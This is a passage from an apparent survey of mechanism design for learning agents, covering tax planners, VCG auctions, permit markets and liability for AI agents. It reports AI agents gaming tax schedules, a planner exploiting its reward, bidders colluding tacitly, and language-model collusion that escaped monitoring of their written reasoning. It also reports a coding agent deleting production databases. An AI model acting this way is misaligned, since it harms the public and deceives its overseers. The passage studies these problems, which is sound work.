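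In a small two-agent version of Cleanup, MetaGrad's planner rewarded one agent for cleaning while the other harvested apples, and their total reward was close to that of a centrally trained pair. With the ordinary planner, both agents competed for the apples.

### The AI Economist

Setting income tax is a harder test for a learning planner than these small games. Although income tax is not a tax on harm, the planner still has to set rates while the taxpayers adapt to them. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates an economy where four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade and build houses. Some agents earn more per house than others. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years and divides the revenue equally among the agents.

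Training was unstable. Early on, agents are unskilled and may find that labour costs plus taxes leave them worse off than doing nothing, so they stop working and never improve. The researchers therefore introduced labour costs gradually and then taxes, starting with very random tax rates so that agents learned to cope with many different schedules. The planner failed to improve if it started learning too early.

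The method was first checked in a simple economy where each agent makes one decision, and the planner's rates closely matched those from a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. In the full economy with four agents, the planner beat a tax based on that formula by 8% on a measure of total utility that gives more weight to low earners, and by 12% on productivity multiplied by equality. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

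Saez's formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher rate on the second-highest bracket led the best builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of low-skilled agents, who paid no tax at that rate.

Yang and colleagues tested MetaGrad in a smaller version of this economy. Without introducing taxes gradually, their planner produced higher welfare than their own version of the AI Economist. That version never outperformed the current US federal rates, although the original AI Economist had. Learned taxes can therefore depend heavily on how researchers set up training.

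### Fish prices

Danassis and colleagues simulate a fishery with a real externality. Each harvester keeps the income from its catch, but catching fish shrinks the stock, which makes fishing harder for everyone. Eight learning harvesters catch four kinds of fish and sell them to buyers with fixed budgets. A learning planner sets the prices, which a government could implement by taxing or subsidising the difference from the market price.

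The planner's reward gives equal weight to the harvesters' income, the buyers' benefit, the fish stock and fairness. The researchers compared the planner with ordinary market prices, which balance supply and demand.

| Outcome | Market prices | Planner, four goals | Planner, fish stock only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock below its natural level | 34% | 28.5% | 26% |
| Stock below its natural level, scarce fish | 97.3% | 82.1% | 63.3% |
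| Episodes in which a stock died out, scarce fish | 9.8% | 4.6% | 2.2% |

When the planner had four goals and stocks were normal, harvesters and buyers each had about 7% less welfare than under market prices. When the stock was the planner's only goal, harvesters lost 31% and buyers gained 1%.

The planner's prices averaged 170% to 437% above market prices, depending on the fish. Buyers had fixed budgets, so they could afford fewer fish at those prices. About 14% of the catch went unsold, which presumably gave harvesters less reason to fish.

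Danassis and colleagues suggest that a government could use smaller price changes as a "nudge". They added a penalty for departing from market prices, which cut the average difference to between 17% and 20%. The smaller changes were easier on harvesters and buyers, but average fish stocks were still 33.6% below their natural level, nearly the same as with no intervention.

### Language models as planner and taxpayers

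*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained networks with prompted language models. Up to 100 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, play workers with incomes and personal backgrounds based on US census data. Each worker decides how many hours to work. Another copy acts as planner and proposes income tax rates after reading a summary of past rates and the welfare that followed.

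The planner did better when it gave workers time to adapt. Welfare reached 62% of the estimated optimum with tax years of 8 steps and 90% with tax years of 128 steps. Longer years brought no further gain. Workers needed about 120 steps to settle after a change in the rates.

In the main test, with seven tax brackets, welfare was 93% higher under the planner's rates than under the US federal schedule. The paper's abstract also reports an improvement over Saez's method. But in both of the paper's detailed comparisons, the researchers got better results than the planner's own rates by adjusting those rates with Saez's approach. With seven brackets, welfare under the adjusted rates was 114% higher than under the US schedule.

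These welfare figures depend on a formula for how much the simulated workers value income and leisure. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of mechanisms designed with machine learning, warns that such results are only as valid as the model behind them. The behavior of an 8-billion-parameter language model acting as a teacher or an entrepreneur is weak evidence of how a real one would respond to a tax.

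### Avoiding the tax

Zheng and colleagues' agents learned to lower their tax by timing their income, without hiding any of it. Suppose a schedule takes half of any income between 40 and 160 and nothing else. An agent that earns 160 in each of two years pays 60 both times. If it instead earns all 320 in the first year, it pays 60 once. The agents learned to do this under the AI Economist's rates, which were high for middle incomes and lower on either side. They did not do it under the US schedule, where rates rise with income, so uneven income is taxed more than steady income with the same total.

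The planner still improved welfare, because it learned alongside agents that were already gaming the rates. But it could respond only to the kinds of avoidance possible in the simulation, where agents could not conceal income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise says that the ranking of these tax policies holds only if people don't respond in ways outside the model.

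A tax on harm has the same weakness. Suppose U can also pollute at night, which earns it 4 and lowers D's payoff by the same 8, and the authority taxes only Fast. With a tax of 8, U switches to polluting at night, and welfare falls from −3 to −4.

LOPT's tax is easier for agents to evade, because it is a percentage of their reward. At a rate of 70%, the tax takes 3.5 of the 5 that U earns from Fast. If U could report earning only 1, the tax would take 0.7, and U would keep 4.3 and go back to polluting. Agents can't misreport their rewards in the experiments, because the planner reads every reward directly from the simulation. Rewards inside a company's own software are much harder to check.

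### What the planner maximises

A planner that learns will try to maximize its reward. If its reward were tax revenue, a tax on Fast of just under 3 would earn the most reward. U would keep running Fast and pay almost 3 every round, and D would keep losing 8. A tax above 3 would prevent the harm to D but raise no revenue.

Even a planner with a better goal can find a shortcut. In one run, Yang and colleagues' tax planner was supposed to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. Taxes change incomes immediately but take time to affect how much agents work. After 1,300 episodes, the planner had found rates that made everyone's income almost equal, and its score rose sharply. The skilled agents then learned to earn less, and productivity collapsed, reaching its lowest point near episode 8,900. Productivity recovered only after the planner changed its rates, and in a real economy people would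 have lived through the collapse.

The planner's goal also determines who gains. When Danassis and colleagues set their planner to optimize only for buyers' welfare, it rose by 15% and the harvesters' welfare fell by 73%. Karten and colleagues let workers vote on who should be planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility than the other two. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year, and welfare rose or fell with each new set of rates.

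### How decentralised a planner is

Agents under a tax choose their own actions, so taxation can be a decentralised alternative to joint training. How decentralised it is depends on what the planner has to observe.

| Planner | What it sets | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Rewards and penalties for actions | Actions and the agents' policy parameters |
| Yang and colleagues, in Escape Room and Cleanup | Rewards for actions | The state, all actions, and the agents' policy parameters and gradients |
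| Zheng and colleagues | Income tax rates | Incomes and trades, but not skills |
| Danassis and colleagues | Fish prices | Fishing effort, stocks, buyers' budgets and rough valuations |
| Hua and colleagues | Tax and allowance rates | The full state, all actions and all rewards |
| Karten and colleagues | Income tax rates | The spread of incomes and utilities, and past welfare |

LOPT's planner needs about as much information as a central trainer. Hua and colleagues describe the planner as centralised and leave a decentralised version for future work. The planner saves computation. With five agents, it chooses 11 numbers at each step (two rates for each agent and a share of the bank to pay out), whereas a central controller chooses among all combinations of the agents' actions. It also leaves each owner in charge of its own agent's learning algorithm. But an owner that refuses to share its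 agent's observations and rewards with a central trainer would object to this planner for the same reason.

Yang and colleagues' planner requires even more, since it needs access to each agent's policy or a copy of it built from the agent's behaviour. Companies would have good reason to refuse, because anyone who can predict how an agent will learn can also exploit that agent.

A road toll is at the other extreme, because the authority measures how slow the traffic is and doesn't need to know who the drivers are, where they are going or how they learn. This works because all drivers on a road cause the same delay and the delay is easy to measure. For U and D, the authority would have to see when U runs Fast and find out what D loses. D has an incentive to exaggerate its loss, since a higher tax on U costs D nothing.

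## Auctions and tradable permits

An authority that doesn't know how much D loses from Fast has to ask D, so it needs a rule under which exaggerating can leave D worse off. The best-known rule of this kind is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973.

### The VCG rule

Each agent i reports a value vᵢ(a) for every possible outcome a. The mechanism picks the outcome a* with the highest total reported value and charges agent i

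pᵢ = max over b of Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(b) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*)

The first term is the highest total value the other agents could have received without agent i, and the second is the value they actually receive. The payment therefore equals the value that the others lose because agent i is present. In an auction of one item to two bidders who value it at 100 and 90, the first bidder wins and pays 90, because the second would have received the item if the first were absent. A bidder's own bid determines whether it wins, but does not affect the price it pays if it wins.

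Truth is an agent's best report. After paying, agent i is left with

vᵢ(a*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*) − max over b of Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(b)

where vᵢ is now its true value. Its report can't affect the last term, so it wants the outcome that makes the first two terms as large as possible. The mechanism picks exactly that outcome if agent i reports the truth, and a lie can only lead to one that is no better for it. This holds whatever the others report, so agent i doesn't have to guess what they will do.

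*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats this payment and the difference reward as the same formula, with the agent's absence as the default action. In both cases, the agent can't influence the term subtracted from its reward. Engineers use the formula to give a learner a clearer signal, and auction designers use it to encourage honesty. But VCG lets the other agents switch to whatever would suit them best without agent i, while a difference reward usually keeps their actions fixed.

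### Charging the victim

The table shows what VCG does with U and D when Fast earns U 5, as before, and when it earns U 12.

| U's reward from Fast | Outcome | U pays | D pays | U ends with | D ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clean | 0 | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| 12 | Fast | 8 | 0 | 4 | −8 |

In the first row, U would have run Fast and earned 5 if D had not been there. It now earns 2 because of D, so D, the victim, pays the 3 that U loses. In the second row, Fast is the better outcome for the pair, and U pays the 8 that D loses.

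D can't do better in either case by exaggerating its loss. If it reports a loss of 20 in the first case, the outcome is still Clean and D still pays 3. If it reports 20 in the second, the mechanism switches to Clean and charges D 12 − 2 = 10, which is more than the 8 it would have lost from Fast.

The payments don't compensate anyone. In the first case, U gives up 3 and receives nothing, because the mechanism keeps D's money. In the second case, D receives nothing.

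VCG is a poor guide to blame because it charges whichever agent changes the outcome that the others would have chosen, regardless of who had a right to what. Ng and colleagues describe the same problem with a buyer and a seller. Under the standard VCG payment, a seller that keeps its own goods has to pay what the buyer would have given for them.

They fix this by changing the first term of the payment, which can be any amount that doesn't depend on agent i's own report. A designer can use this freedom to pick a default outcome and charge only for departures from it:

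pᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(default) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*)

If the default is Fast, U in effect has the right to pollute. D then pays 3 for Clean, U receives 8, and an outside party has to provide the other 5. If the default is Clean and Clean is also the best outcome, nobody pays anything. With the same default, if Fast earns U 12, U pays 8 and D receives 10, and the difference again comes from outside. Reporting honestly is still each agent's best strategy in every case, but the mechanism may now pay out more than it collects.

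### Several victims and several polluters

VCG handles some group problems better than bargaining does. If ten victims each lose 0.8 from Fast, the mechanism still picks Clean. Without any one of them, the others would still lose 7.2, so Clean would still have won and no victim pays anything. None of them has a reason to leave the others to pay. (Ng and colleagues rely on the same kind of outvoting when they argue that other agents could stop an AI system from turning everything into paperclips.)

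The mechanism also handles the two polluters who each do no harm on their own, because it chooses both agents' actions at once. It picks Clean for both, so neither has to choose Clean before the other does. D pays 6, the total the two polluters give up.

However, the proof that truthful reporting is optimal covers only an agent that lies alone, and a group can gain by lying together. Suppose Fast earns U 12 and two victims lose 4 each, so social welfare is 4, compared with 2 under Clean. If each victim reports a loss of 20, the mechanism picks Clean, and neither pays because the other's report alone would have led to the same choice. Together the victims avoid a loss of 8, but social welfare falls by 2.

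### Values that include future payments

Ng and colleagues extend VCG to a shared world that changes over time. At each step, every agent reports a value for every joint action, and the mechanism picks the joint action with the highest total. The agents therefore choose only what to report, not how to act. They then collect their rewards, and each pays its social cost according to the VCG formula.

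An agent's value for an action has to cover what follows from it:

vᵢ(h, a) = qᵢ(h, a) − cᵢ(h, a)

Here h is the history so far, qᵢ is the total reward the agent expects from now on if the mechanism keeps choosing, and cᵢ is the total the agent expects to pay at later steps.

Ng and colleagues use the example of a factory to show why cᵢ matters. The factory can make one unit of a product in each of two periods. Three customers want one unit each and value it at 100, 80 and 60. The third customer arrives only in the second period, so the best plan serves the other two, in either order. Whichever of them is served second has to outbid the third customer and pays 60.

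If the customers report only their future rewards, whoever goes first pays nothing. The second customer could then report 81 instead of 80 for going first, break the tie in its own favour and save 60. If the reports also subtract future payments, the first customer values going first at 100 and waiting at 40, and the second values them at 80 and 20. Whoever goes first then pays 60, the same as whoever waits. The first customer ends with 40 and the second with 20 in either order, so the second customer gains nothing by lying.

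The outcome is even worse when agents ignore each other altogether in their reports. If each customer assumes it will eventually get a unit, none has a preference about who goes first, and the mechanism may assign the first unit to the customer who hasn't arrived. That unit perishes, and the total value falls from 180 to 100.

Future payments also weaken the guarantee of honesty. In a single round, an agent does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. Over several rounds, an agent's true value depends on what it will pay later, which depends on what the others will report later. Ng and colleagues can therefore prove only that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that an agent does best by being truthful if all the others are truthful too. Their proof works backwards from the last step, which is an ordinary VCG decision.

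To work out these values, an agent also has to know a lot, including how the world responds to every joint action and what every other agent wants. Ng and colleagues call these assumptions extreme and suggest that agents learn instead. Each agent would keep many models of the world and give more weight to those that had best predicted its rewards and payments. Such agents should approach an equilibrium if each takes seriously the strategies that the others actually use, but the paper doesn't test this, and its experiment uses far simpler learners.

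### Learning the prices

Sometimes agents don't know what an outcome is worth to them until they have tried it. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of companies that share a cluster of computers. Each company learns what a level of service is worth by using it, then reports the value it got. The mechanism has to learn the best outcome and the right prices from these reports.

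The prices are harder to learn than the outcome. D's payment of 3 depends on what U would earn from Fast, an action the mechanism would otherwise never choose. To estimate those earnings, the mechanism has to let U run Fast occasionally, which lowers welfare by 5 each time. After m such tests, the estimate is off by roughly 1/√m, so the charges over T rounds are off by roughly T/√m in total. The welfare lost to testing and the total error in charges balance when m is about T^(2/3), and both then grow at that rate. For a million rounds, that is about 10,000 tests.

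Kandasamy and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep the welfare regret, the agents' regret and the seller's regret all growing more slowly than T^(2/3). Their own algorithm nearly matches this rate. An ordinary bandit algorithm, which only has to find the best option, can achieve regret that grows as √T.

The guarantee of honesty also becomes approximate, because an agent that reports after every round can accept losses early on to mislead the mechanism and profit later. With this algorithm, the total gain from lying over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the gain per round shrinks towards zero, but a patient agent may still profit from lying. Keeping test rounds separate from ordinary ones gives better protection against lying than mixing them, but worse protection for agents against overcharging.

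Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, take this to a world with changing states, in a method known as Markov VCG. The price for agent i is now

pᵢ = V(π₋ᵢ; R₋ᵢ) − V(π*; R₋ᵢ)

R₋ᵢ is everyone's reward except agent i's, π* is the best policy for all agents, π₋ᵢ is the best policy for a world without agent i, and V is the expected total reward. The mechanism never runs π₋ᵢ, so ordinary trial and error would reveal little about that policy. Lyu and colleagues' algorithm therefore explores widely at first, without trying to collect reward. Its regret also grows as T^(2/3), which they prove is the best possible rate.

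In this model, only the mechanism takes actions. It would control the river, while U and D would report their rewards and pay their bills. This arrangement is close to central optimisation with prices added.

Several later methods need weaker assumptions. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) learns the prices from past records, so it needs no new experiments. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) covers auctions that never end, although its bound includes a small per-round loss that may persist. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), the mechanism pays agents a constant amount during test rounds and ignores their reports when it chooses what to test, so agents can benefit from lying only later. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) achieves regret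 of order √T, but for a different problem, which is to pay agents as little as possible for honest reports.

### Two refineries

Under cap-and-trade, an authority caps total pollution, issues permits for that amount and lets firms buy and sell them. A firm that makes more profit per ton will pay more for a permit, so the authority doesn't have to know each firm's costs.

Ng and colleagues work through an example with two oil refineries. Each earns 20 cents a litre and can make up to 100 million litres of fuel a day. The cleaner refinery emits

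s(y) = y³/5 − 12y² + 200y + 888

tons of greenhouse gas a day when it makes y million litres, and the dirtier one emits twice as much. With no price on emissions, both run at full capacity.

If each ton of emissions costs a refinery $190, the paper's estimate of the damage per ton, the cleaner refinery produces 62.7 million litres and the dirtier one produces 50.7 million. The paper reports combined emissions of 28,682 tons, but its formula gives 15,524 + 12,517, or about 28,040. The third option is to cap emissions at 15,000 tons.

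| | Emissions, tons a day | Fuel, million litres a day | Profit minus damage at $190 a ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 302,664 | 200 | −$17.5 million |
| $190 a ton | 28,040 | 113 | $17.4 million |
| 15,000 permits | 15,000 | 97 | $16.6 million |

Ng and colleagues present the cap as a way to avoid the economic modelling behind the $190 figure. But somebody still has to choose the cap of 15,000, and if $190 is right, that cap is too tight. The auction reveals what pollution is worth to the refineries but not how much harm it does, because the people it harms don't bid.

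A cap does make the quantity of emissions certain. If the profit on a litre doubled, emissions under the $190 charge would rise to about 73,000 tons, while the cap would hold them at 15,000.

### The price of a permit

The authority in the example sells the permits in five lots of 3,000. Each lot is sold in a second-price auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Ng and colleagues first assume that the refineries are greedy, meaning that each bids the extra profit the lot would bring it at that moment.

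| Lot | Cleaner refinery's bid | Dirtier refinery's bid | Winner | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.4m | $6.1m | Cleaner | $6.1m |
| 2 | $1.6m | $6.1m | Dirtier | $1.6m |
| 3 | $1.6m | $2.4m | Dirtier | $1.6m |
| 4 | $1.6m | $0.9m | Cleaner | $0.9m |
| 5 | $1.0m | $0.9m | Cleaner | $0.9m |

The total is about $11.2 million, or $747 a permit. The cleaner refinery wins 9,000 permits but profits by only $3.1 million, compared with $5.3 million for the dirtier one.

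The cleaner refinery does badly because it ignores future payments. If it let its rival win the first lot, the rival would bid only about $2.4 million for the second. The cleaner refinery could then win its most valuable lot at that price and make $6.0 million on it.

So $747 isn't a good benchmark for what honest bidders would pay. A single VCG auction of all five lots would give the same split of permits. The cleaner refinery would pay $2.1 million for its three lots, which is what they would have been worth to its rival. The dirtier refinery would pay $1.4 million for its two lots. That comes to about $235 a permit.

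Ng and colleagues then replaced the greedy bidders with two Q-learners, simple reinforcement learning agents that keep a table of how well each bid tends to do in each situation. The learners could see only how many permits each side held, and could bid up to $8.4 million in steps of $50,000. The experiments differed only in the reward.

| Bidders | Average price of a permit |
|---|---|
| Greedy | $747 |
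| Honest, in a single VCG auction | $235 |
| Q-learners, own profit | $100 |
| Q-learners, joint profit | $0 |
| Q-learners, own profit minus the rival's | about $550 |

### How bidders collude without talking

With joint profit as their reward, the learners began taking turns. Both bid zero for the first lot, and a random draw decided the winner. The winner then bid zero again so the other could win the second lot, and they split the remaining lots the same way. In the run that Ng and colleagues describe, the learners ended up with the same 9,000 and 6,000 permits as the greedy bidders but paid nothing for them.

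This result is unsurprising, since two bidders that share all their profits are in effect one company. The price of $100 is more worrying, because each of those learners cared only about its own profit, yet they paid less than half of what honest bidders would have paid. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep a price in their favour without any agreement or communication.

A second-price auction can easily have a Nash equilibrium at a price of zero. The winner pays the loser's bid, but the loser earns nothing whether it bids zero or just below the winning bid, so a Q-learner never learns to bid higher. The winner can also bid so high that outbidding it would cost the loser more than the permits are worth, in which case neither agent gains by changing its own bid. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, honest bidding is always among an agent's best choices, but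 it need not be the only one.

Collusion didn't add any pollution here, because the cap held. But the public lost the revenue, and the authority could no longer tell from the permit price how tight the cap was. A price of zero normally means that the cap is too loose to matter, but this cap cut output by half.

Prices can also be high in an unhealthy market. In one run with opposed rewards, the cleaner refinery bid $1.9 million for a lot worth $1.0 million to it, because its rival would otherwise have gained over $4 million. It bought all 15,000 permits, and the two refineries' combined output was 62 million litres instead of 97 million.

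Each result comes from a single random seed, so chance may have affected the exact prices. But other researchers have found similar behaviour in larger markets. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that learning bidders kept electricity prices above the competitive level, particularly when the grid was congested, although nobody had instructed or designed them to collude. The paper calls its results an "alarm bell" rather than conclusive evidence.

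Researchers disagree about why learners like these arrive at high prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) reviews studies in which Q-learners that set prices punish a rival for undercutting them, as members of a human cartel would. Other studies trace the high prices to flaws in how the algorithms learn, and deep reinforcement learning agents have ended up closer to competitive prices. Better learners would probably avoid high prices caused by those flaws, but they might also be better at enforcing a cartel. The review also cites evidence that language models collude in auctions, though less when the models differ from one another, and that monitoring their written reasoning fails to detect the collusion.

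Ng and colleagues adapt the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, which resists collusion. An agent that reports honestly can expect at least a fixed amount of utility however the others behave, and these guaranteed amounts add up to the highest possible welfare. A group of agents can't gain by lying together, because the honest agents still get their guaranteed amounts, which leaves the group no more than its members were guaranteed for honesty. The agents pay one another, so the payments sum to zero. The drawback is that the designer has to know or learn every agent's values, the same information that VCG asks the agents to report.

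### Who puts in the missing money

The simplest way to balance VCG's budget would be to give D's payment of 3 to U, but U would then have an incentive to exaggerate what it earns from Fast. If U reported 9.9, the mechanism would still pick Clean, since 9.9 − 8 is less than 2, but D would pay U 7.9 instead of 3.

A theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 shows that no redesign can fully avoid this kind of problem. No mechanism for trade between two parties with private values can always be efficient, balance its budget and leave both parties willing to take part, as *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) summarises the result. The theorem applies when neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. It also covers mechanisms in which honesty is only an equilibrium, so weakening the truthfulness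 requirement in that way doesn't help.

In the case of U and D, each arrangement gives up something different:

| Arrangement | Always the best outcome | Both take part willingly | No outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG with the standard payment | Yes | No, U gets 2 and could have had 5 | Yes |
| VCG with Fast as the default | Yes | Yes | No, it needs 5 |
| D makes U a single offer | No, the offer may be too low | Yes | Yes |

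The 5 in the second row is the whole gain from switching to Clean. With that default, outsiders always have to put in as much as the deal is worth.

Under standard VCG, honest agents provably never end up below zero if they value every possible outcome at zero or more. But if U can ignore the mechanism and run Fast, it earns 5, so a guarantee of at least zero gives U's owner no reason to sign up.

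### Computation, privacy and patience

VCG requires even more computation than central optimisation. In Ng and colleagues' protocol, ten agents with five actions each would have to submit about 9.8 million values per agent at every step. The mechanism then has to find the best joint action, and to calculate the payments it has to repeat the search ten times, leaving out a different agent each time. If it uses an approximate method that finds a good joint action but not the best one, the proof that agents can't gain by lying no longer holds, because an agent may be able to steer the mechanism to a better joint action by misreporting its values.

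The reports also expose each agent's values. Ng and colleagues describe a variant, the exponential VCG mechanism, that hides them by choosing partly at random. It picks outcome a with a probability proportional to

exp( (ε/2) · Σᵢ vᵢ(a) )

for values between 0 and 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Honesty is still optimal, but small groups pay heavily for the privacy. With rewards scaled down to fit and ε at 1, the mechanism would pick Clean for U and D only 58% of the time. If Fast harmed ten agents by 8 each, it would pick Clean 99% of the time.

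Differences in patience cause a less obvious problem. An agent that looks 50 steps ahead puts no value on rewards or harms 100 steps away. If U's waste took ten years to reach D and D planned only five years ahead, D would report no loss, and the mechanism would let U pollute for free.

Even if every agent looks ahead indefinitely, the most patient one comes to dominate. Suppose one agent discounts each further step by 1% and another by 10%. Today, a reward 50 steps away counts about 117 times as much for the first agent as for the second, so an efficient plan increasingly favours the first. Ng and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, from an article by Paul Milgrom, in which the most patient agent ends up as a "dictator" and the plan no longer serves the group.

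Learning doesn't remove this difficulty. A mechanism that learns centrally can use every agent's data, but it seems to require all the agents to plan over the same period. Agents that learn separately can plan over different periods, but each usually sees only its own part of the data.

### Proposing prices instead of reporting values

In other mechanisms, agents send short messages instead of a full list of their values. A message might contain the amount of a resource an agent wants and a price it proposes, and a formula turns everyone's messages into an allocation and payments. Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability*, list the advantages over VCG: agents keep their values private, payments sum to zero, and bad equilibria like the refineries' zero price can be ruled out. Their own mechanism has a single equilibrium,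 which maximises welfare, and they prove that agents can learn to reach it.

The proof requires each extra unit of the resource to be worth less to an agent than the one before, but the refineries don't meet this condition. When the cleaner refinery reaches about 1,470 permits, its possible output jumps from about 4 million litres to 28 million.

*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) applies the approach to federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without showing one another their data. Contributing data is costly, so each organisation would rather rely on the others. In the paper's mechanism, every organisation proposes how much data each one should contribute and a price for it. No organisation can influence the prices it faces. At equilibrium, each organisation gets back what it spent on its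 data and pays for all the data it uses, at a price equal to the benefit it would get from one more sample.

Every Nash equilibrium of this mechanism maximises welfare, and the payments sum to zero. As long as nobody's data harms anyone else, no agent would do better by training alone. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the result describes equilibria and doesn't show how agents that don't know one another's values would find one. Alkarmi and colleagues don't yet have a distributed algorithm for that, and in their experiments they computed the best contributions centrally.

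An older mechanism pays each agent its Shapley value, the average of what that agent adds to every possible group of participants. Data is worth more to a small group that has little of it, so this average overpays agents and they contribute too much. In a test with three agents that each held 400 images of handwritten digits, some agents left the Shapley mechanism when data was expensive to contribute, and the newer mechanism gave higher welfare.

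Two of the conditions matter for U and D. At least three agents must benefit from each agent's data, so the mechanism can't handle a case with only two parties. The mechanism also gives an agent that does net harm a reason to leave. A hospital that records its data differently, for instance, might make the shared model worse for the others. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that such an agent ends up worse off than if it had trained alone. In federated learning, its leaving solves the problem because it takes its harmful data with it. But if U left a market for clean water, it could still pollute the water that flows down to D.

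## Tracing harm and enforcing payment

A charge restrains U only if U can't avoid it by leaving the scheme. In most of the experiments so far, agents couldn't leave, because the software that ran the game also adjusted their rewards. No such software controls an AI agent operating on the open internet. To charge that agent, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the agent, find something that the agent or its owner can lose, and have the power to take it.

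### The odds of having to pay

Each of these steps can fail. Suppose somebody notices D's loss 80% of the time, traces it to U in half of those cases, and manages to collect in 90% of the cases traced. U then pays 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of the time. If q is this probability and F is the penalty, U expects to pay qF for running Fast. To make U count D's loss in full, the penalty has to be

F = 8/q

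which is about 22 here.

A larger penalty makes up for weak tracing only as long as U can pay it. If U and its owner together have W to lose, their expected payment is at most qW. U earns 3 more from Fast than from Clean, so at q = 36% it gives up Fast only if W is above 8.3. An owner could set up a separate company to run U and leave only 5 in the company's account, making the company what lawyers call judgment-proof. The expected payment would then be at most 1.8, so U would keep running Fast however large the fine was.

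### Whose agent was it?

AI agents are not legal persons, so a court can collect only from a person or company behind one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which means verifying that person's or company's identity and linking it to the agent or its actions. The name need not be public, because an intermediary could hold it and release it for a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

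Chan and colleagues also propose an ID for each running copy of an agent, because copies of the same model can work for different users and behave differently. An agent can also start sub-agents and divide a harmful task among them, and an ID could link their activity back to the original agent. Existing tools do this badly because a login token works for only one service and several users can share an IP address.

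If a new ID is free, U could run Fast, abandon its old ID and come back under another name, losing little. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version of this problem in which one party poses as many to claim more than its share. The paper proposes requiring proof, for some purposes, that a unique human stands behind an account. It also proposes that agents carry signed credentials, for example for completed transactions, which regulators could revoke. A good record takes time to build, so U would lose something by abandoning the ID attached to it.

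Credentials are only as reliable as the organisation that issues them. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One analysis found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Identity checks also put innocent people at risk, because leaked records could expose whistleblowers or help attackers choose targets.

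### What a log can prove

Some harm is easy to see. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS Software, according to Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Harm that builds up slowly or comes from many agents is harder to trace. Tomašev and colleagues want a tamper-proof ledger of all agents' actions. Software would monitor the market and flag suspicious activity, and a second layer of software could freeze an account while gathering evidence. Human experts would decide only the hardest cases.

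A ledger records what U did, but to measure harm, a court still has to choose a counterfactual baseline, which describes what would have happened otherwise. The court also has to find the cause of the harm. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes, including a flaw in the underlying model, a malicious user, an attack by another agent, and a problem that arises only when agents interact.

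Good records do help with the two polluters. D loses 8 whether one or both run Fast, so neither polluter adds to the harm when the other runs Fast. If the log shows that both did, a court can make each pay 4. Each then gets 5 − 4 = 1 from Fast, but would get 2 from Clean. A polluter that runs Fast alone pays the full 8 and gets 5 − 8 = −3. Clean is therefore better for each of them whatever the other does, and the court doesn't have to work out the best joint action.

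Tomašev and colleagues would go further and have the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single entity, like a corporation. A victim would not have to prove which member did the harm, but the members would still need a rule for dividing the bill. If the two polluters always split it equally, U1 would still owe 4 after switching to Clean alone, because U2's waste would still cost D 8. Switching would leave U1 with −2 instead of 1, so it would keep running Fast.

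Agents that run on their owner's computer may leave no record with any outside company. Chan and colleagues suggest that other agents could report incidents they witness. They also suggest tying reports to verified identities, because D could make false claims about U, and AI could write many convincing ones.

### Blocking an action or undoing it

Ghoroghi points out that a sanction works only if the agent values what the institution controls. For heating and other building systems, Ghoroghi proposes software that checks each agent's commands against a physical model and blocks any that break the rules before they reach the machinery, so no payment has to be collected for them.

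But the model can be wrong, and conditions can drift past a limit even after the software refuses a command. Approved commands also use up shared capacity. If the software approves requests in order of arrival, every agent has a reason to claim capacity before the others do. The designers then need a rule for sharing capacity, which is the same problem that auctions and prices are meant to solve.

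Another option is to undo the action, which is possible for a mistaken bank payment but not for an injury. Chan and colleagues warn that easy reversals also give developers and users less reason to be careful, and they suggest charging for reversals through insurance premiums or co-payments.

### Making the owner liable

Once a court knows which agent did the harm, the law has to assign payment to someone, such as the developer of the model, the company that sells the agent, or the user who sets it to work. If the developer owes D the 8 but U's owner chooses between Fast and Clean, the owner has no reason to choose Clean unless the developer passes on the cost.

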